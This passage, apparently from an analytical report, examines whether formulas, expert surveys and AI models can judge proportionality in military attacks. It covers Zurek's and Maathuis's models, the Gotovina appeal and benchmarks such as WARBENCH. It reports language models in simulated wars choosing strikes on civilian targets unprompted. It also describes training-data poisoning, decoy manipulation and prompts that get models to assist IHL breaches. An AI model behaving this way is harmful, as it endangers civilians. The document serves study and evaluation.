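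A constant *p* also makes acceptable harm proportional to advantage. If three deaths are acceptable for an advantage of 10, then 300 are acceptable for an advantage of 1,000. The ICRC's 1987 Commentary rejects this, holding that incidental losses should never be extensive, however important the target. Other lawyers think that a large enough advantage can justify even extensive harm. A formula with a constant *p* implements the second position but includes no justification for it.

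Zurek and colleagues think the main difficulty lies in the value functions, which score attacks for advantage and harm, rather than in *p*. They report that experiments have verified some of the tests, but call the scoring the "key technical and moral challenge" and probably the most controversial part of their approach. To obtain the functions, they propose either that engineers write a formula based on the weapon and the numbers of soldiers, civilians and buildings, or that a program learn to predict the scores human assessors give to many possible results.

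Alternatively, a commander could supply the scores for each attack. Zurek and colleagues consider automatic scoring much more controversial, though they note that human judgement still influences it indirectly, through whoever writes the formula or labels the examples. They leave open whether that influence amounts to human control. Like those who fix a limit in advance, the people who write the formula or label the examples never see the attack.

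The design separates scoring from the legal tests. Zurek and colleagues want the tests to be explicit so that an investigator can follow them, but would allow less transparent methods, such as neural networks, to produce the scores. They argue that commanders cannot state exact weights either, for instance for each extra adjutant killed or waiter injured.

The comparison is fair up to a point. A commander who cannot state a weight can still answer questions about why this headquarters mattered and why the attack could not wait until the waiters had gone home. The system's record might show that an attack scored 9.9 for advantage and passed every test, but an investigator could check each comparison in it and still not know why the score was 9.9. The explicit part of the design is then mostly arithmetic, and the judgement lies in the scoring, which is the hardest part to explain.

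As an example, they imagine the enemy's high command meeting either in a museum full of art or in a hotel with civilians inside, and they accept that equally reasonable commanders might disagree about whether to attack. The law can tolerate both decisions, but a value function has to give the art and the hotel guests definite scores.

### Whether a child's life should weigh more

Zurek and colleagues agree that any commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, and think a simple formula can represent that preference. They are less sure whether a farmer's death is less grave than a health worker's. One reason to give the health worker more weight is that patients may die without treatment. But a planner could account for this without ranking the two lives, by giving both the same weight and adding the patients' expected deaths to the harm.

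The same method does not resolve the debate about children. People who would give a child's death more weight can point out that a child loses more years of life and has had no say in the war. Article 77 of Additional Protocol I also requires "special respect" for children. But the proportionality rule refers to "loss of civilian life" and does not rank civilians by age. If years of life counted, an old woman's death would count for less than her daughter's, which many people who want to protect children would reject. The special respect in Article 77 might call for extra precautions near a school without changing the weight of any death.

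A proportionality formula has to specify how much a child's death counts relative to an adult's. Let *w* be the weight of a child's death when an adult's death counts as 1. Suppose one strike is expected to kill one adult and two children, and another is expected to kill four adults. Their harm scores are 1 + 2*w* and 4. If *w* is 1, the first strike scores 3 and is less harmful. If *w* is 2, it scores 5 and the second strike is less harmful. The order changes when *w* passes 1.5.

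A programmer who leaves *w* out sets it at 1, because every death is then counted once. That may well be the best reading of the treaty, but it is still an interpretation, and a programmer can write it into the code for counting casualties without anyone having discussed it. A commander may never have thought about the question either, but would at least face it if a planner reported that most of the people in the building were children.

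The calculation would also need the ages of the people near the target. If analysts can estimate only the total number of people in a building, a system with a special weight for children needs a further estimate of how many of them are children. Two systems could then use the same *w* and produce different verdicts because their population data differ.

### Models that start from the verdict

Clara Maathuis, a researcher at the Open University of the Netherlands, has tried several other techniques. Maathuis (2026) objects that current tools often treat proportionality as a static threshold or a linear trade-off, which fairly describes a test with a constant *p*. Her models avoid the single ratio, but they need another basis for classifying an attack as proportionate or disproportionate.

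The earlier models are Bayesian networks, which link factors through tables of probabilities. In *Modelling the Influential Factors Embedded in the Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2023), Maathuis and Chockalingam used one to represent the factors that influence a proportionality decision, and demonstrated it on three cases related to real incidents and to scenarios in the research literature. Their *Tackling Uncertainty Through Probabilistic Modelling of Proportionality in Military Operations* (2023) proposes one network that classifies an attack as proportional or disproportional and another that estimates degrees of proportionality.

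Suppose such a network's tables give a strike a 90 per cent probability of being proportional if civilian harm is low and a 30 per cent probability if harm is high. If analysts put the chance of low harm at 60 per cent, the network calculates the overall probability that the strike is proportional as 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 66 per cent.

The analysts' 60 per cent is an estimate about the world, and they can check how reliable such estimates are by comparing past predictions with what happened. The 90 and 30 per cent are harder to interpret. To derive them from past strikes, someone would first have to decide which of those strikes were proportional. The 30 per cent might mean that three lawyers in ten would accept the strike, or that one lawyer is 30 per cent confident. The law also has no category for attacks that are 66 per cent proportional, so someone would still have to choose a cut-off.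 Trying a network on three cases can show how its factors affect the result, but three cases are too few to show how often the result is right.

Two models from 2026 use a fixed table instead of probabilities. The table grades civilian injury, civilian deaths and military advantage as low, medium or high, and records damage to civilian objects as yes or no. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 combinations, and an expert rule labels each one proportional or disproportional. Such a table is more flexible than a single ratio because it could, for example, allow medium harm for a high advantage but never allow high harm. But the grades are coarse. If "high" begins at ten deaths, a strike expected to kill 11 people gets the same grade as one expected to kill 400.

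Maathuis says the tables come from experts, and bases one model's data on an earlier structured vocabulary for cyber operations. Neither 2026 paper names the experts, reports whether they agreed or prints all 54 labels, so readers cannot check the source of the verdicts both models depend on.

The first of these models, from Maathuis's *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2026), simulates a series of attacks. At each step the program draws a combination at random, looks up its label and adds one to a running total of proportional or disproportional attacks. Lawyers disagree about whether civilian injury includes psychological harm, and Maathuis uses the model to study what changes if it does. Of the 54 combinations, 34 are proportional if only physical harm counts, and 30 if psychological harm counts too.

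Over 100 simulated steps, the share of disproportional attacks rises from 37.0 to 44.4 per cent when psychological harm is counted. Those percentages are 20/54 and 24/54. If every combination is equally likely, the simulation can only reproduce the proportions already in the table, apart from random variation. Maathuis also reports that the difference is highly statistically significant. The test confirms that the two tables differ, which was already clear from the labels, but it does not show whether either table follows the law.

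The model can still be useful for exploring a policy. A ministry considering whether to count psychological harm could see which kinds of strike its rules would newly exclude, and how much that would matter under different assumptions about where it fights. It would first need to check the rules, because Maathuis writes that a higher military advantage pushes an attack towards a verdict of "disproportionate", the same reversal as in the printed test of Zurek and colleagues. Maathuis may have misdescribed the diagram, but only the full table could settle that.

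The second model learns the table by trial and error. In Maathuis's *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2026), a program sees one of the 54 combinations, answers "proportional" or "disproportional", and receives 10 points if the answer matches the expert rule or loses 10 if it does not. It stores a score *Q* for each answer to each combination and updates it in the usual way for this technique:

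new *Q* = old *Q* + α × (*r* + γ × *F* − old *Q*).

Here *r* is the reward, α sets how quickly the scores change, *F* is the best score available in the next situation, and γ sets how much the future counts. Q-learning is useful when present choices affect later ones, as in chess. In this model the next combination comes up at random whatever the program answers, so on average *F* favours neither answer. The program only has to learn which answer earns the points in each of the 54 combinations.

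In the version with physical harm alone, training ran for 1,000 rounds, and rewards levelled off after about 100. The program then classified all 54 combinations correctly. It also reached 100 per cent accuracy in the version with psychological harm, after Maathuis adjusted the settings and allowed more exploration.

This accuracy measures how well the program memorised the expert rule. The test used the same combinations the program had been trained on, and a programmer could have obtained the same answers by copying the table into the software. The result shows that the learning method works on a small set of fixed rules, which is a reasonable first step for an engineer, but it provides no evidence that the program could judge a strike that nobody had already classified.

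The two papers also differ on psychological harm. In that version, the Q-learning model has 32 proportional and 22 disproportional combinations, while the simulation has 30 and 24. At least two combinations must therefore have different labels, although both papers use the same grades and draw on expert rules. Each model matches its own table, so testing its accuracy against that table cannot show which labels are right.

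Maathuis leaves further work with experts and comparison with historical engagements to later research. Without this work, the accuracy figure does not measure whether the program's judgements agree with the law. If someone swapped the "proportional" and "disproportional" labels and retrained the program, it would approve the attacks it had rejected and still be 100 per cent accurate.

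## Whether competent people agree on what is excessive

Testers can score a program's judgements only against judgements they already trust. To find out whether such judgements exist, researchers can give the same cases to many experienced officers and lawyers and measure how closely they agree. If one officer would accept two civilian deaths for a given target and another would accept twenty, no program can match both.

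### What officers and scholars answered

In an experiment reported in *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) asked participants how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each of two wartime scenarios. According to *Study Reveals*, an Israel Democracy Institute article about the experiment, the participants were 289 academics in the law or philosophy of war from 11 countries, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and 960 American citizens.

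The researchers assessed reliability by three criteria. Convergence means that experts give similar answers to the same case. Sensitivity means that their answers change when a relevant fact changes, such as the target's importance. Robustness means that biases have little effect on the answers. Officers and academics did well on sensitivity, unlike the lay participants, but neither group of experts reached reasonable convergence.

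Experts can take the right facts into account and still disagree about what is excessive. Suppose one officer accepts 2 deaths for an ordinary headquarters and 6 for one worth three times as much, while another accepts 20 and 60. Both triple their limit when the value triples, but their limits differ by a factor of ten. In Zurek and colleagues' formula, these officers would agree about the structure but disagree about the coefficient *p*.

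Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the team had hoped experts would help it find the coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of deaths, but they could not. He also called military value "a matter of subjective judgment". Some of the spread may therefore come from differences in how important participants imagined the target to be, rather than from different views about civilian lives. Better intelligence could reduce disagreement about the target's importance, but not about civilian lives.

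The Israel Democracy Institute also reports large differences between the answers of Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers. It says that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. Survey answers are weak evidence of how either army behaves in war. The officers came from only two countries, so it is also hard to tell whether doctrine, recent wars or something else explains the gap. Because the lay participants were all American, nationality may also account for some of the difference between lay people and experts.

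Commanders usually have more help than survey participants. *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) contrasts deliberate targeting, in which a force can assess the expected harm carefully, with dynamic targeting in the heat of battle. Commanders who discuss a planned strike with their staff and a lawyer might reach more similar limits than survey participants do. They might also just move towards the view of the most senior person present.

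An earlier Israeli study suggests why officers might disagree. Kimhi and Kasher (2017), in *Moral Dilemmas in Military Situations*, asked 357 regular combat soldiers, reservists and students how much force soldiers should use to neutralise a "most wanted" terrorist. They examined whether the answers were associated with religiosity, political attitudes, authoritarian personality and agreement with the principle of proportionality, and report results in line with their hypotheses. Because they asked about force rather than a number of deaths, their study does not replicate the later experiment. But if political attitudes help to predict what a soldier considers acceptable, then labels collected from one army in one decade reflect its members' political attitudes as well as their understanding of the law.

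Commentators on the 2020 experiment propose relying less on numbers. Amichai Cohen, a lawyer at the Israel Democracy Institute, concludes that applying proportionality should focus on what a force does before deciding to attack and on how it investigates the harm afterwards. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character rather than rules or outcomes.

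Both proposals fit the requirement of good faith, and an investigator can check whether an officer asked who lived next door. But two officers can follow the same careful process and still set limits of 2 and 20, so the safety of the people next door would depend on which officer was on duty. Neither proposal gives a programmer a set of correct answers.

### A margin of 200 metres

Judges have also tried to use a number to decide whether attacks were lawful. In August 1995, Croatian forces shelled the towns of Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac during Operation Storm, an operation to take control of the Krajina region. To decide whether the gunners had aimed at military targets, the ICTY trial judges treated any shell that landed within 200 metres of a legitimate target as aimed at that target, and any that landed further away as evidence of an indiscriminate attack. In their 2011 judgement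 they convicted two commanders, Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač, and sentenced them to 24 and 18 years.

A computer could apply the test, but nobody could say where the 200 metres came from. The appeal judgement, ICTY (2012), sets out the evidence the trial judges had. Konings, a Dutch artillery expert, said internal factors could shift the point of impact of a 155-millimetre shell fired from 14.5 kilometres by up to 55 metres in range. He said external factors such as muzzle velocity, wind speed, air temperature and air density could each shift it by another 18 to 60 metres. Rajčić, a Croatian artillery chief, gave an error of about 70 to 75 metres in distance for a 130-millimetre gun at 26 kilometres. Leslie, an officer with the United Nations in Knin, thought a first shot within 400 metres of the target was acceptable.

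Konings's figures alone can produce very different margins. If the largest errors from all four external factors push the shell the same way, they add up to 55 + 4 × 60 = 295 metres. If the errors are independent and partly cancel out, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 132 metres. The 200-metre figure lies between these, but the trial judges presented no such calculation. The guns that shelled Knin also fired from 25 to 27 kilometres away, and Konings had said that errors grow with distance.

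The appeal judges unanimously held that the trial judges had erred by adopting a margin unconnected to the evidence and giving no reasons for it. They also criticised the trial judges for using one margin for all four towns even though the firing distances differed by up to eight kilometres and they had made no finding about the guns or the distance at Obrovac.

The judges disagreed about what followed from this. The majority thought that, without an established margin, it could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a legitimate target. It found the remaining evidence insufficient and acquitted both men. ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary for Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* (2012) records that Judges Agius and Pocar dissented from this part of the judgement. According to the SENSE Center, Pocar asked whether the majority thought the correct standard was 400 metres, 100 metres or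 none at all. Agius objected that the majority had in effect made the margin infinite, so that a court could hardly ever call an attack indiscriminate.

The 200-metre margin concerned distinction, since it was a way of inferring where the gunners had aimed. A number that defined "excessive" would be harder to justify. An army can measure how widely its shells scatter in a given wind by firing them on a range, but it has no such test for how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify. The Gotovina trial judges did consider it disproportionate to fire shells at places where Milan Martić, the leader of the Krajina Serbs, might have been. The appeal judges objected that the trial judges had not made a concrete comparison with the military advantage or any findings about the resulting casualties, but did not supply a ratio of their own.

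### If the law permits a range of answers

The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY's prosecutor predicted much of the experiment's result twenty years earlier. In its 2000 report, the committee thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury. It added that commanders with different doctrines, combat experience and national histories would not always agree in close cases. It still chose the reasonable commander as the standard because it expected such commanders to agree in many other cases that the harm was clearly disproportionate.

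Gillard also finds that some cases are clear. In a passage that Just Security quotes, she gives two examples from military manuals. Bombing a single fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city would cause excessive harm, but bombing an ammunition depot with a farmer ploughing nearby would not.

On this view, the law rules out the extremes and leaves commanders to decide the cases in between. Two commanders who decide such a case differently can both comply with the law, which fits the "fairly broad margin of judgement" in the Commentary. Each training example would then need one of three labels: acceptable, excessive or open. A program trained on these examples should refer open cases to a person.

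Averaging the experts' answers would remove the range that the labels are meant to preserve. Suppose ten officers consider the same target and give these limits for civilian deaths: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 10, 15, 20 and 40. The mean is 10.8 and the median is 6.5. A strike that would probably kill eight civilians is within the limit if the programmer uses the mean but over it if they use the median. Half the officers would accept the strike. If the officer who answered 40 had been on leave, the mean would have fallen to about 7.6, and the strike would have exceeded both the mean and the median.

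Someone must also decide how much agreement makes a case clear. If all ten officers must agree, a strike is clearly acceptable only when it would kill at most one civilian, and clearly excessive only when it would kill more than 40. Under that rule, asking more officers can never narrow the disputed range and will probably widen it. If nine out of ten is enough, the range shrinks to between 2 and 20 deaths. The treaty does not set the required level of agreement or specify which officers to ask. Given the survey's result for American and Israeli officers, panels from the two armies would probably produce different ranges.

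An officer's willingness to accept 40 deaths does not show that the law permits them. If every sincere answer counted as lawful, the most permissive expert would set the limit for everyone, and the objective test in *Galić* would be redundant. De Wijze and colleagues conclude that their findings cast doubt on the protection civilians receive, even from forces that try to obey the rule. A range that included everyone's answer would describe this problem accurately but would not solve it.

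### If there is a right answer that people miss

Two doctors can disagree about whether an X-ray shows a broken bone, even though one of them must be wrong. Officers may disagree about proportionality in the same way, because they are tired, inexperienced or biased. If so, a program without these flaws might judge proportionality better than the people who trained it.

How much averaging helps depends on the kind of error. Each officer's answer can be modelled as the right answer plus a bias that all the officers share and an individual error. If the individual errors are independent and cancel out on average, averaging the answers of 100 officers reduces the typical individual error to a tenth of its size but leaves the shared bias unchanged. A model trained on the labels of officers who all overrate the advantage of an attack would learn to overrate it too.

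Majority votes have the same weakness. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority of independent voters is more reliable than any one of them, provided each is right more often than not. If 101 independent officers each have a 60 per cent chance of classifying a strike correctly, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but if each has a 40 per cent chance, it will be wrong just as often. Officers who attended the same staff college are not independent, so even a competent panel would gain less from its size than this calculation suggests.

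The typical American officer and the typical Israeli officer gave different answers to the survey scenarios, so they could not both be right if the scenarios had a single right answer. The survey does not show which was closer, and there is no better measurement that would settle the question.

A reviewer can detect some errors without knowing the right answer. Suppose an officer approves a strike when told that 90 of the 100 people in a building will probably survive, but refuses it when told that 10 of them will probably die. The facts are identical, so at least one answer is wrong. A program that receives only the numbers would treat the two descriptions alike, which is an improvement, but it could still be consistently too strict or too permissive.

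Researchers could find out how much of the disagreement comes from error by giving the same officers more detail and a chance to discuss the case, then asking them again. Officers who had misread the map or imagined a different target should then change their answers. Disagreement that remained after everyone accepted the same facts and had heard the same arguments would look more like the range of answers that the law leaves open. But a survey cannot rule out that one side is wrong about how much a civilian life should count.

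Experts probably disagree both because the law allows a range of reasonable answers and because some of them make mistakes. The text of the law fits the first explanation better, since it sets no exact limit, but an answer based on a misread map is still a mistake. Keeping each expert's answer, with the facts and reasons behind it, is therefore safer than merging the answers into one label, which would not show whether, for example, nine experts all agreed or split five to four.

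Merging experts' judgements can even produce a verdict that most of them reject. Suppose a strike is lawful only if the planners have taken all feasible precautions and the remaining harm is not excessive. Three lawyers assess the strike as follows.

| Lawyer | Precautions sufficient? | Remaining harm acceptable? | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |

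Two of the three think the precautions sufficient, and two think the remaining harm acceptable. A program that takes a majority vote on each test would approve the strike, although two of the three lawyers consider it unlawful. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. It arises whether the lawyers disagree by mistake or because they hold different reasonable opinions, so whoever collects the labels has to decide whether experts should vote on each test or on whether the strike is lawful.

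### Measuring how hard a case is

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA (2024)) is funding a related measurement programme, ASIMOV, which aims to develop quantitative benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of military scenarios and for how ready autonomous weapons are to operate in them. The programme does not build weapons. Seven contractors are trying different approaches, and its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said at the start, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

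One contractor, Kitware (2024), announced a $3.9 million contract and a team that includes the University of Pennsylvania and Duality AI. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from these organisations, presents a working framework with test results. The framework breaks down five principles, such as that a system should be reliable and governable, into 135 things a simulation can record, such as whether a drone has detected a particular vehicle.

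Each of these observables has a table that rates conditions from 10 to 100. For vehicle detection, the table covers the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. The difficulty of a test is the *lowest* of these ratings, because a success should earn credit only for the easiest condition. In one example, light rain rated at 20 sets the difficulty at 20, and thick fog rated at 100 would not raise it. This rule awards credit cautiously, but the resulting number is a poor measure of how hard the scene was.

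A drone's score is the lowest difficulty among the tasks it passed, and a separate confidence figure gives the share of tasks it passed. In a worked example, a drone passes tasks rated 30, 50 and 80, and gets a score of 30 with 100 per cent confidence. When it fails the task rated 30 on the next run, its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to about 67 per cent, so an official who looked only at the score would think the drone had done better.

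Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone that searched for targets such as a mobile radar, using 215 configurations with 12 levels of difficulty. The drone was good at recognising objects and people and usually accomplished its mission. But it was bad at holding back from marking targets near civilian bystanders, even in easy configurations, and the researchers concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. A test of mission success alone would have missed this problem. The test did not require agreement about what is excessive, because it checked a fixed rule about marking targets near bystanders. The law has no such rule and permits some attacks that endanger bystanders.

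Much of what the framework calls ethical difficulty is difficulty in seeing. Its example of an easy case is finding an object in an open field on a clear day, and its example of a hard one is finding it in clutter in the rain. But an officer may have a perfect view of a headquarters with twelve cleaners inside and still not know whether to attack it. The amount of disagreement among experts might better measure how hard that decision is. By that measure, if 100 officers all had the same facts, a strike that 98 of them would refuse is an easy case, and one that divides them equally is hard. Users of the framework can also change the rating tables, so two armies could rate the difficulty of the same scene differently.

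*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command (2025)* proposes a more cautious approach to testing AI in simulations. It would measure the ethical principles that designers can express as metrics, such as categories of harm to non-combatants, and leave the others to the commander, who would assess them before choosing a course of action.

Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, has returned to the problem with DARPA funding. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose a readiness score in which 0 means that the planned use of a weapon is illegal and 1 means that it meets the legal minimum. Higher numbers show percentage improvements on that minimum, and added letters mark ethical abilities beyond it, such as deliberately reducing civilian casualties as far as possible. Arkin and his colleagues describe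 the method but report no test results. Their example is a drone that finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi.

A military lawyer would define what counts as 1, which is sensible, and armies already rely on legal advisers in this way. But if military lawyers disagree as much as the experts in the survey, one adviser could score the attack on the convoy 0 and another could score it 1, and every higher score would depend on which adviser set the baseline.

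## Whether models that learn from examples avoid the problem

An engineer can train a model on examples without choosing a proportionality coefficient or defining "excessive". The engineer collects cases and the answers people gave, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside the model, often billions of them, until the model's answers resemble the people's.

### What training replaces

Suppose each past case *x* has a label *y*, such as "acceptable" or "excessive". Training searches for settings θ that make the total error small:

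Σ *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), *y*).

Here *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) is the model's answer to the case, and *L* measures how far that answer is from the label. People choose the cases, the labels and the measure of error, and the program finds θ. The objection to short, fixed rules is much weaker against such a model, because the importance of one fact can depend on hundreds of others without anyone having to list the combinations.

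A model that learns from examples still trades expected deaths against military advantage. A tester can show this by keeping every other fact about a strike the same and raising the expected deaths one at a time. If the model approves the strike at six deaths and rejects it at seven, its limit for that target is six, even though nobody wrote that limit down. The limit may vary between targets in sensible ways that a short formula could not capture, but it may also vary with the wording of the report the model is given.

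Large language models need even less preparation, because nobody has to label air strikes for them. They learn to predict the next word in huge collections of text, and developers then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. They also accept ordinary prose, which weakens the objection that a program can respond only to facts its designers made a place for. If an analyst writes that thirty pairs of shoes are outside a supposedly empty building, a language model may infer that people are inside, even if its designers never planned for information about shoes, but somebody still has to notice the shoes and mention them.

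The choice of examples largely determines a learned model's judgements, as the formula did before. A model trained on an air force's archive learns what that force approved, lawful or not. If staff dropped doubtful targets before a file reached the commander, the archive will contain few refusals to learn from. Better labels are hard to get from experts, because they disagree about what is excessive.

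The supplier of a commercial language model chooses the text it learns from and the people who rate its answers. Shoker and Dorsey note in *Testing the Limits* (2026) that such ratings vary with the raters' backgrounds and can introduce subtle biases. Curl, Henderson and colleagues warn in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (2025) that private interests shape these models and make them unreliable guides to what words mean. A ministry that relies on a purchased model to interpret ordinary words such as "excessive" and "feasible" therefore also relies on choices the supplier made for other customers.

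### Ninety simulated wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) compared how three companies' models choose targets in the same situation. In each run of a simulated air war, one model controlled all six fictional countries. On each of 14 days, each country could choose up to three of 30 actions, which ranged from peace talks to air strikes. The available strikes were on five military targets, five "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five civilian targets such as hospitals. Each model completed 30 runs, ten in each of three regions.

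| Model | Civilian strikes per run | Runs with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 (Meta) | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

With only 30 runs per model, the number of civilian strikes differed reliably only between LLaMA and Gemini. Region made no reliable difference to that number, but time did. The share of daily rounds that included a civilian strike rose from 2.5 per cent in the first four days to 25.3 per cent in the last five.

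Each run allowed up to 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 actions, so even LLaMA rarely chose civilian targets. But the list described one of these actions as air strikes on dense urban neighbourhoods, which no lawful plan includes. The experiment shows that a model can propose such a strike without anyone asking for it, and that an army's choice of supplier affects how often this happens.

Drinkall's study shows less about whether the models can apply IHL. Drinkall instructed them to treat their decisions as having real consequences for human lives, but did not mention the law. Half the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression, and no human players faced the same choices. All three models are also older than the ones armed forces can now buy.

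Drinkall also measured tolerance for civilian harm by assigning each type of civilian or dual-use target a fixed number of deaths, based on three of the deadliest comparable events in a conflict database. The average for the strikes chosen rose from 16.5 deaths early in the simulations to 27.7 late in them. These figures are less reliable than the strike counts because the paper's lists disagree. One assigns 86 deaths to a refugee camp, while another assigns 64 to the camp and 86 to a school. Military targets have no harm figure, so a strike on a command bunker beside an apartment block counts as causing no civilian deaths. The simulation therefore cannot test proportionality, which concerns the civilian harm caused by striking military targets.

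### Reciting the rule and applying it

Language models answer questions about the text of the law accurately. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military documents on the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. Three language models drafted the questions and people checked them. The best performers, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, answered 95.4 per cent correctly, and the weakest listed, Mistral 7B, answered 81.1 per cent correctly. Guessing among three options would yield about 33 per cent.

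In one sample question, destroying a target would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage, and the task is to identify the main constraint on the attack. The correct option restates the proportionality rule. The other two options are that any civilian death makes the attack unlawful and that no restriction applies. A student could answer correctly after reading one page of a textbook. No question written under this method could require a judgement about whether 15 deaths are too many, because every correct answer had to follow unambiguously from the source document.

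Scores can be much lower when a model has to reason through a situation. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on scenarios about human rights law, annotated by human rights lawyers and other professionals. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.339 to 0.577 out of 1, and results on individual tasks ranged from 0.025 to 0.774. Human rights law differs from IHL, so these figures do not predict how the same models would assess an air strike. They do suggest that a model's knowledge of a rule is a poor guide to whether it can apply that rule.

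Another kind of test measures whether models will help users break the law. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, sent eight models 322 prompts that called for breaches of 161 rules of customary IHL, the unwritten law that states create through their practice. Most models refused most of the requests, but prompts that used technical language or asked for computer code exposed weaknesses. A high refusal rate helps protect against someone who openly wants to commit a war crime, but planners who want to obey the law ask different questions, such as whether destroying a railway bridge is worth the lives of four passengers.

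*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to that work. It turned 136 episodes from wars since 1945 into anonymised scenarios with legal difficulties, such as human shields or a headquarters beside a protected building. Nine models each wrote a plan of action for every scenario and were scored on the share of legal constraints their plans respected. Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic, scored 92.0 per cent, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0 per cent. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31.0 and 38.5 per cent, and one of them fell to 7.5 per cent after the researchers compressed it to save memory. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 per cent of all violations.

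To measure compliance, the researchers had to decide which plans were disproportionate. Three experts in military law wrote a checklist that compares expected advantage with expected harm on the basis of earlier cases. Three language models, all among the nine being tested, then applied it to the plans. Although the tested models had no formula to follow, the scoring still relied on a fixed set of criteria. A compliance score of 92 per cent therefore measures agreement with this checklist, and other experts might have written a stricter or looser one.

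Li and colleagues also asked five models to judge plans from 27 scenarios using their own legal judgement instead of the checklist. On average, the models' agreement with human experts fell from 88.9 to 71.1 per cent, and the share of compliant plans they wrongly judged non-compliant rose from 6.2 to 20.0 per cent. The second pair of figures seems to rest on only 13 compliant plans, because each model's rate is a multiple of one-thirteenth. Even so, every model agreed with the experts less often without the checklist. These early-2026 models were better at applying experts' criteria than at supplying their own, although people had hoped that learned models could do without such criteria.

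### Unfamiliar wars and false reports

A trained model is most reliable on cases that resemble its examples. Li and colleagues scored the plans' tactical quality from 0 to 1, separately from their legality. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.93 in wars between states but 0.75 in "hybrid" conflicts, where fighters may be hard to identify, and 0.94 in open country but 0.80 in cities. The researchers suggest that training text contains more about conventional wars between states. But hybrid and urban warfare may also be harder, and without scores from human officers nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity.

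The researchers then removed sentences from the scenarios. Claude's tactical score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40 per cent of the sentences were missing, and to 0.52 when 60 per cent were. With so little information, the models often compared only the numbers of troops on each side, instead of asking for clarification or becoming more cautious. A planner who did this could breach the duty to verify targets.

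Contradictory information lowered the models' scores more than missing information did. When the researchers replaced 40 per cent of the tactical details with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, Claude's score fell to 0.48. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the other. A human staff would also struggle with this much contradictory intelligence, and the scores measure tactics, so they do not show how far legal compliance fell. But an enemy at war will try to create these conditions. It might also learn which details affect a model's classifications. For example, if children's bicycles outside a house reliably lead a model to classify it as a family home, the enemy can put some outside a command post.

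An adversary can also tamper with the examples. Harvard Law School reports a discussion of whether ChatGPT could replace judges, in which one speaker described research by Google computer scientists. For as little as $60, someone could buy expired web addresses, post false material there and plant a false fact in a language model that later trains on it. Officers can be deceived too, but they can discard a false story once they discover the deception. Developers may find it harder to identify which of a model's answers depend on one false page among billions.

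### A war-crimes appeal decided by a language model

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) compared GPT-4o with 31 American federal judges by giving it an experiment the judges had already taken part in. The case was a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes trial. It had four versions, which varied in whether the defendant was described sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

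Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Sympathy had affected the human judges' decisions more than precedent did. The experiment had only about eight judges for each version, so it gives a rough picture of how judges behave. It also concerned one defendant's guilt, in an appeal with briefs and precedents, rather than a decision about whom to attack.

Lawyers use the term "formalist" for a judge who follows rules and precedents closely and gives little weight to other considerations. University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* quotes a Washington Post column suggesting that the judges' responsiveness to "legally irrelevant" factors might show either their fallibility or their wisdom. In proportionality judgements, which of these it shows depends on the factor. Civilians' nationality has no bearing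 on how much their deaths count, so a model that ignored nationality would follow the law more closely than an officer who considered it.

But formalism needs rules or precedents to follow, and the law has few on what counts as "excessive". A formalist model might instead rely on whatever looks most like a precedent in its training text, such as an army's casualty cut-off. It would then be treating an administrative rule as a legal limit. Nobody has shown that current models do this, but testers could check by adding an irrelevant threshold to a scenario and seeing whether the verdict changes.

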